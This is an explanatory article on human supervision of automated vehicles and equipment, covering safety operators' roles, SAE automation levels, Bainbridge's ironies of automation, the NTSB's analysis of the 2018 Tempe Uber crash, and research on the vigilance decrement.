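# Human supervision and vigilance in automated vehicles and equipment

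## What the human supervisor is there to do

In human supervision of automation, a person watches a machine that runs by itself and steps in when it goes wrong. Control rooms, aircraft and factories have relied on this for decades, as do companies that now test self-driving cars and trucks on public roads. The *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates such a vehicle and monitors the road while the system is on. The *safety operator*, also called a safety driver or test driver, is the trained person inside a test vehicle who watches both the road and the system and must step in when the system fails. The job is difficult largely because very little happens on most trips, and people are often poor at watching for rare events.

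### Why a test vehicle needs a backup

Developers do a lot of testing before a vehicle reaches public roads. The usual order, set out in the UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials, is bench tests and simulation, then a closed track or private road, then public roads. Developers test on public roads partly to find situations that nobody thought to simulate. The software will make mistakes there, and the human supervisor has to keep them from causing crashes.

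A vehicle that gets into difficulty cannot always make itself safe by stopping. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe two cases from San Francisco in 2022 where stopping caused the problem. In June, more than half a dozen driverless taxis halted in the middle of a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, another stopped on the streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Neither incident directly injured anyone, though the same behaviour in front of an ambulance might have. Stopping also depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the vehicle will carry on at the same speed.

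A person can deal with both problems, at least in principle, and UK law requires that a safety driver or operator be ready and able to override the vehicle during a trial. The Department for Transport's code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), adds that this person should be monitoring the traffic and the vehicle's systems even if the system never asks for help. According to the code's update history, the government revised it in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements.

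### What the operator does, minute by minute

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, gives the safety operator a single responsibility, which is to operate the vehicle safely. This responsibility includes two functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs.

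Suppose a test car is approaching a junction where a cyclist is waiting to cross. The operator has to watch the cyclist, as any driver would, but also check whether the car is slowing down and whether the display shows that the system has detected the cyclist. If the car isn't slowing, the operator must decide whether the system has failed or just brakes late, and then brake or steer, perhaps after an hour without using the controls.

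Deciding whether to intervene is difficult for a safety operator. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing a hazard, but an operator may wait a moment to see whether the car will brake, which leaves less time to stop. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres during each second of waiting. An operator who knows how the system normally behaves can wait less, which is one reason the consortium wants operators to learn how the system detects objects and plans its path, and where its known limits are.

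Supervising a test drive also involves keeping records, because finding a fault is of little use if nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. SAE International (2020), the engineering body behind many of the car industry's standards, tells test programmes to report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently so that engineers can trace the cause. But somebody typing a note is not looking at the road. For early testing, it recommends at least two people on board with a clear division of labour, so that the safety operator can concentrate on safety while a co-driver helps with the systems and the notes. After the trip, the crew should make sure every unplanned intervention has been recorded.

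### Who is driving, and who is only on call

People often confuse the safety operator with several other roles, and the usual vocabulary doesn't clear up the confusion. That vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels by how the work is divided between person and machine.

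At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person still watches the road and corrects the system immediately when needed. Someone using adaptive cruise control and lane centring together on a motorway is at Level 2 and is still the driver.

At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, within set limits such as certain roads, speeds or weather. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who doesn't have to watch the road but must respond when the system signals them to intervene. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. After the signal, the system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds.

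A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself within its operating limits, so no human has to take over. A Level 5 system can do the same without those limits.

| Role | Where the person is | Who drives while the system is on | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | In the test vehicle, at the controls | The system under test | Watch road and system throughout; step in without waiting for an alert |
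| Driver using driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | Driver's seat | The person, with help | Watch the road throughout; correct the system |
| Person on call (Level 3) | Usually the driver's seat | The system | Stay fit to drive; take over on request or after an obvious breakdown |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | The system | Advise the vehicle or answer its questions |
| Remote driver | Elsewhere | The remote driver | Steer, accelerate and brake over a data link |

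The SAE levels have no separate category for the safety operator. Read strictly, they make anyone aboard a Level 4 vehicle a passenger while the system is on, which is plainly wrong for someone whose job is to prevent a crash. This happens because a level describes what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. SAE states explicitly that a Level 4 design remains Level 4 on a test vehicle, even though a test driver has to supervise it. The label "Level 4" on a prototype therefore doesn't show whether it can yet manage without a human.

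In practice, the operator of a Level 4 prototype has to be at least as watchful as a Level 2 driver. The danger is that operators think of themselves as on call, as at Level 3, and wait for an alert that an immature system may never give. Thieme and colleagues report a related concern from earlier workshops in the same series, that the levels probably oversimplify what people do at the higher end, where they may have fewer tasks but need to pay much more attention to those that remain.

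The two remote roles differ in who moves the vehicle. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because it has detected an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, and the system does the driving. A remote driver works the steering and brakes in real time. If the connection lags, the assistant's car sits and waits, while the remote driver's car brakes late. (SAE's own definition of a remote driver is wider than the one in the table. It takes in a person standing beside a car and parking it with a button on the key fob.)

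The UK code also allows a safety driver to be outside the vehicle if they can resume control from there. This person has a safety operator's duties and uses a remote driver's equipment. Vehicles with no safety driver fall under a separate pilot scheme, according to UK government guidance for the emergency services.

### The same job in other places

People who supervise other automated equipment have the same role. In a chemical plant, automatic controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady while an operator watches the displays and takes over when a fault upsets the process. On an automated metro line, the equipment may set the speed and make the station stops while the driver watches the track and drives by hand when the equipment fails. A worker tending a robot cell, a fenced area where a robot arm welds or moves parts, watches for jams and misplaced parts and stops the arm to clear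 them.

These jobs differ mostly in whether the machine can stop and what happens if it does. The robot can usually stop with little lost production. A chemical process may be slow and expensive to shut down safely, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. A car can stop, but it may end up in the path of a lorry.

### Some terms

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. The *vigilance decrement* is the drop in detections, or the slowing of responses, as a person keeps watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying it systematically in the 1940s, with radar operators in mind.

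*Situation awareness* is knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is likely to do next. A driver has it if they know that a motorcycle is behind their left shoulder and about to overtake. A *takeover* is the change from automated to human control, whether the system asks for it or the person decides on it. A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still make a bad takeover, for example by swerving into the motorcycle.

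*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than needed, usually because it has rarely failed. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch, complacency grows as the system keeps working reliably, so an operator can be complacent from the first minute of a shift.

Complacency is also easy to mistake for fatigue. Fatigue slows reactions and weakens concentration, and rest is the remedy, but a complacent operator may already be fully rested. Complacency differs from deliberate distraction, in which the person chooses to do something else, such as looking at a phone. Thieme and colleagues say the operator of a test car was looking at a phone in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. A complacent operator can be watching the road without checking what the car is doing. The three reinforce each other, since a phone, for example,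 is more tempting in a car that has driven perfectly for a month.

The consortium's guide warns that as the technology improves and failures become rarer, operators have to stay vigilant for longer stretches, and that repeated success in testing does not reduce the need for oversight.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what remains for human operators once designers have automated everything they can. She answered that the more advanced the system, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become.

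Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with the designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. By taking away the easy parts of the work, automation can make the hard parts harder.

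Automation leaves the human supervisor two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over from it, and it undermines the takeover first. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators changing a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators moved the output smoothly to the new level with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshot and corrected. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average.

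Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over at once lacks this knowledge, now called situation awareness, and must act on minimal information.

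Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation reliably. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and needs automatic alarms. Someone must still notice when an alarm fails, and making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they will, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Worse, an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

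Laboratory tasks with very bare displays are weak support for the word "impossible", and a road gives people much more to look at. The argument about lost skill also needs some adjusting for cars, because a safety operator can drive the test vehicle by hand for part of a shift. This is close to one of Bainbridge's own suggestions, that every plant operator should have a short period of hands-on control. Operators rarely get to practise emergencies in normal testing, so the consortium asks for refresher training on a closed course, with evasive manoeuvres and faults that the trainers introduce on purpose. It rules out deliberate faults on public roads. Bainbridge also objected to artificially raising the failure rate to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

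She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence, because no set of procedures covers everything. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues similarly that the profession that studies people at work tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its solutions would work without that variation. For example, a company wants its safety operator to follow the protocol exactly, but puts that person in the car to handle situations that the protocol's writers didn't foresee.

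How far Bainbridge's pessimism applies to a test vehicle depends largely on how long the operator has to respond. She thought manual shutdown was workable if the operator could leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening. If there was less time, responses practised on a realistic simulator might help. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A prototype car in city traffic is close to that last case, but its operator, unlike someone watching a reactor's dials, can often see the hazard before the system makes a mistake.

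## The 2018 Tempe crash and the failure of supervision

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Street lights lit the road, she was in clear view for more than five seconds before the crash, and the car had a safety operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months working out why neither the automated system nor the operator stopped the car. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually detailed record of how human supervision can fail.

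### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It rounded a gentle bend and passed under a highway overpass at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
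| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead; classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that it will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
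| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle"; makes the same two predictions in turn | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", now in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
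| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software kept mispredicting where she would go. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. As a result, the software predicted for four seconds that she would stay out of the car's way while she walked steadily across the road.

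The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber had reason to expect jaywalking. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers, and its training course included them.

The one-second delay in braking was deliberate, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded during the wait, in which the car covered nearly 19 metres. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a crash after that, the car would brake. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

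Removing the wait would probably not have saved Herzberg by itself. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

### The safeguards Uber had removed or left unused

The NTSB mainly criticized Uber for removing or neglecting several safeguards that might have caught a failure, even though the company knew its system would sometimes fail.

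The Volvo had its own factory-fitted *automatic emergency braking*, which brakes the car when it predicts a collision, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

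Volvo later simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than the pedestrian function's 43 mph limit. But Thatcham Research, in the UK, got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it much more slowly. In Volvo's simulation the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the benefit must have come from braking hard immediately.

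Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017. Before then, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars.

Some employees expected lone operators to become bored and distracted, according to *Death By Uber 1*, which draws on a Wired article. It belongs to a four-part critique of the crash investigations by Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness. A few days before the crash, at least one supervisor asked for the second person back because cars with a lone operator often returned damaged. The NTSB thought a second person could have spotted the hazard and reminded the operator of her responsibilities.

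The tablet gave a lone operator another reason to look away from the road, although Uber limited entries to one or two touches while the car was moving. The tablet doesn't explain this crash, because the operator had last used it 19 minutes earlier.

The last unused safeguard was a camera that faced the operator throughout every trip. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and with so few checks, the true number was probably higher. Uber's rules made phone use at the wheel a dismissal offence, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

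The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated manager for road-testing safety to consider these decisions together. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also handled road-testing safety.

### The operator's record

Rafaela Vasquez had a good record as an operator, but it did not show Uber whether she watched the road. She had joined in June 2017 and completed three weeks of training, which included closed-course practice in scanning for jaywalkers. By the NTSB's count, she had completed the loop 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* puts her total experience in that mode at 152 hours. She had no reprimands, and Uber gave her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

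About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. A television show streamed on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the trip on public roads. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg a lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

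She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this. In another account from her, which Green gives, she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a second phone. She was not watching the road in either account. The streaming records prove that the show was playing but not that she was watching it. Uber's policy banned hand-held phones but allowed a mounted, hands-free device for official duties. If Uber expected lone operators to read work messages while the car was moving, the company was itself adding to the distraction.

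The NTSB ruled out inexperience and found no evidence that the operator was fatigued. It also ruled out impairment by alcohol or drugs, but relied on a police officer's examination at the scene because nobody tested her for either.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
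|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator, who watched the road and made notes | Two; the one in the driver's seat only watches and takes over |
| Attention checks | Occasional review of recordings | Camera sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
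| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the system drove | Always on |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second wait; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No wait; brakes hard even if only to reduce the impact |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | Software did not assume they might cross | Software allows for crossing and keeps an object's track when its classification changes |

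The lower speed alone made a large difference because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs about 70 percent less distance to brake to a stop from 25 mph than from 45 mph.

Uber also later resolved the conflict between the two braking systems by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority when both tried to brake. Nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that these changes required technology that didn't exist before the crash.

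Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the point when the actual car had hit her, and braked in time to avoid her. This shows that Uber had fixed the faults the crash exposed, but not how the software would handle a situation nobody had thought of.

The attention camera might have helped well before the final glance. Under the new arrangements, the 26.5-second glance more than 23 minutes before the crash would have triggered a chime and a report to a supervisor, though the supervisor might not have acted on the report in time.

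Uber also set up a separate safety department and began work on a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for controlling risks. It expected the system to take four to five years to build. At the hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt urged other companies to do the same. "You do not have to have the crash first," he said, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*.

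### Could an attentive operator have stopped in time?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine.

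This finding depends heavily on the NTSB's estimate that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at first, because drivers on a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away and she was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

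That figure looks conservative. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. The operator could therefore have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking, minus a little time for the brakes to reach full force.

Darkness was less of an obstacle than it appears in the dashcam video that police released, where Herzberg seems to come from nowhere. NTSB investigators who visited at night found that the street lights lit her path well enough, and a police lighting study reported by Phoenix New Times (2019) found that the video made the street look much darker than it was.

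In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green argues that many ordinary drivers would also have hit Herzberg. He fairly objects to a police test in which an officer saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer knew what to look for, and the stand-in was in a spot that Herzberg reached only when the car was about half that distance away. Green also points out that someone approaching from the side stays at a nearly constant angle in the driver's view, so the driver sees little movement until the last second.

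His own estimate of the time available, 1.25 seconds or less, is weaker. He starts from 350 feet (107 metres), which he treats as the NTSB's measurement of how far away a driver could see her, and applies the police's reductions for surprise and for differences between drivers. But 350 feet was the distance at which the radar first detected her. The NTSB found that the view was clear from there, but did not find that this was the farthest distance at which a driver could see her.

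Green also argues in *Death By Uber 3* that supervisors respond more slowly than drivers, citing a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson. When a vehicle pulled in from the side, people driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

An operator in Tempe who took 2.4 seconds to brake after the car reached the straight would have done so 1.5 seconds before impact. That is too late to avoid the crash by the NTSB's calculation, but just in time by the simpler calculation. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on at almost the same moment and the car usually missed Herzberg. So even a slow operator who was watching the road had a fair chance of avoiding her, and a better chance of hitting her at a much lower speed, if she was noticeable enough as the car reached the straight.

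This counts against Green's claim in *Death By Uber 4* that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". Green contradicts this claim in the third part, where he accepts that the odds would have been better if she had been looking at the road.

### Was her inattention predictable?

Green is more persuasive about who created the situation. The NTSB wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it called long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Green asks how the operator can then be the probable cause while the company that put her in that position is only a contributing one. He suspects that investigators tend to blame the last person who could have prevented a crash, and he finds this inconsistent because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure came just as late.

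Inattention was predictable across the operators as a group, since Uber had caught 18 of them using phones even though it rarely checked. But this operator put her phone in place before setting off, and the show was playing by the time she reached the public road, so her mind was not simply drifting after a long watch. Dozens of uneventful laps may explain why it felt safe. Green says that nobody could watch the same road with focused attention for 73 laps, and he may well be right, but some wandering of attention was much less dangerous in this job than a 26-second look at the console.

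Green also describes the car as Level 3, but Uber's rules required operators to watch throughout, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, rather than wait for a warning. The system did warn of some problems, however. Nineteen minutes before the crash, it sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. An operator who gets reliable warnings about minor faults may come to expect them for serious ones too.

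A company that plans its testing around ordinary-driver standards will expect faster reactions and steadier attention than it is likely to get. Those standards are more reasonable for judging whether an operator should have been watching the road at all. The evidence supports both sides of the dispute. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe, and Uber had good reason to know that some of its operators would not be attentive. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The criminal case dealt only with the operator, who later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

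## How attention fades or holds during long monitoring

The Tempe operator was distracted by her phone, but people also miss rare events when they are trying hard to see them. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when British airmen searching for German submarines kept overlooking signals on their radar screens. The airmen were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more signals as a watch went on.

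### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, partly to find out how long a radar shift should be. He built a test that was simpler than watching a radar screen and at least as monotonous. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white face, one step each second. They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

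*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on monitoring published by the US National Academies, describes a test in which people monitored a clock for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Another group worked for half an hour and rested for half an hour, and their performance had fully recovered when they returned to the clock.

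Mackworth also gave some participants a second task. One group had to listen for a telephone message, which made them worse at watching the clock. When the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, they detected far more signals. Another group watched a display of an aircraft and expected more signals once it entered a danger zone, but this warning had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the first group's improvement to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect by itself.

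Shalev concludes that keeping up performance over long periods is beyond human capacity, which seems too strong. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, they fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Participants got worse but still detected more than half the signals. Missing a quarter of failures would still be a serious problem for a safety operator, and some of these participants missed that many from the start.

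Most of the decline in attention comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as a jumping pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He harshly criticized the studies, however, because most gave participants very little practice and many averaged the results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the curve that changes fastest. According to the National Academies chapter, at least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes. A two-hour limit on monitoring may therefore help with fatigue, but it comes too late to prevent most of the vigilance decrement.

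### Failing to see and failing to report

A fall in detections doesn't show whether the person watching has become worse at telling signals from everything else, or sees signals as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one.

*Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities by counting *hits*, which are signals that the person reports, and *false alarms*, which are reports made when there was no signal. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer an amount of evidence that varies randomly. Signals give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the ranges overlap, so some harmless events look more suspicious than some signals.

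*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an inspector checks 100 faulty parts and 1,000 sound ones in an hour, catching 84 of the faulty parts and wrongly rejecting 23 of the sound ones. The hit rate of 84 percent converts to a z-score of 1.0 and the false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent to −2.0, so d′, the difference between them, is 3.0. In a later hour the inspector catches only 69 faulty parts, a drop that could have several causes.

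| What has changed | Faulty parts caught, out of 100 | Sound parts rejected, out of 1,000 | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first hour) | 84 | 23 | 3.0 |
| The inspector wants more evidence | 69 | 6 | 3.0 |
| The inspector is worse at telling the parts apart | 69 | 23 | 2.5 |
| The inspector's mind is elsewhere 18 percent of the time | 69 | 19 | 2.6 |

The same drop in detected faults can have different causes, which call for different remedies. An inspector who has become too cautious may only need to hear that rejecting a few good parts is fine. Better lighting might help one who can't see the faults, and a break might help one who is daydreaming.

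In a test car, a false alarm is an intervention that turns out to be unnecessary, for example because the car was about to brake anyway. Operators who try to avoid false alarms wait longer before stepping in, and a company that criticises its operators for unnecessary interventions may be teaching them to do this.

Daydreaming makes an inspector's sensitivity hard to measure. An inspector who isn't paying attention reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the formula gives a lower d′. Sensitivity then appears to have declined, even though the inspector sees the faults perfectly well when paying attention.

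### What changes during a watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity during long monitoring. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate follow the dispute through the next six decades.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile the results by proposing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one experiment, people listening for a slightly louder tone than usual lost sensitivity at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. Others listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which needs no comparison with memory, and kept their sensitivity at both speeds. Every group became more cautious about reporting a tone.

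In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analyzed 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the claim that sensitivity declines during vigilance tasks. Most of these tasks are so easy or so short that participants make hardly any false alarms. If someone makes only one or two at the beginning, the number can hardly fall. Growing caution then reduces hits but not false alarms, so calculated sensitivity falls even if the participant's actual sensitivity has not changed.

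The researchers tested the idea by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easy to confuse with the targets and so led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets and these confusing words, they no longer found a loss of sensitivity over time, but people still became more cautious.

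Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, replied that this experiment was unsuited to measuring either change. But the complaint about false alarms remains valid. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, similarly criticize studies that report only the share of signals detected.

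A newer method largely avoids the problem by using signals that range from faint to obvious. Researchers plot how often people report a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. If people grow more cautious about reporting signals, the curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. If their minds wander, they sometimes miss even obvious signals, so the top of the curve stays below 100 percent.

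*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults. In the last part, participants had more lapses, responded more cautiously and were less sensitive, but the evidence for lost sensitivity has since weakened. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of more caution and only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. A preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), also found that caution and lapses explained most of the decline.

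The largest of these experiments, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used the same approach with 356 people. Its task was designed to provoke a loss of sensitivity, with 40 judgements a minute on a display full of moving visual noise. Caution and lapses increased again, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis in the same paper traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

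Several of these studies share researchers and methods, so they count for less than the same number of independent ones. However, when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a different task in 2022, the evidence again shifted from lost sensitivity to lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, also conclude that caution and lapses are the robust findings. Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule out lost sensitivity everywhere, and they seem right about faint signals that come quickly. In most monitoring, people late in a watch can probably still see the signal but are slower to act on it, or aren't attending when it comes.

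### Competing explanations

The most popular explanation is *resource depletion*, which holds that watching uses up some limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. This fits with the fact that people find monitoring tiring and stressful. But if depletion reduced the capacity to tell signals apart, sensitivity should fall, particularly in a fast and difficult task, and the 356-person experiment counts against this. Depletion might still cause lapses. The theory is loose enough to allow this, and that looseness is one of its weaknesses. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes the theory as qualitative and vague at best.

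According to underload theories, by contrast, the job demands too little of people, so they respond automatically or start thinking about something else. This explains the increase in lapses well but the increase in caution less well, since a person whose mind has been wandering has no particular reason to demand more evidence on returning to the task.

Changing expectations explain caution better. James Deese suggested in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have appeared and use it to predict the next ones. Angus Craig later analysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then cut back until their reports roughly matched the true number. The design of many experiments encourages this. As Teichner pointed out, participants usually practise with far more signals than they will get in the test, so they start the test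 expecting too many.

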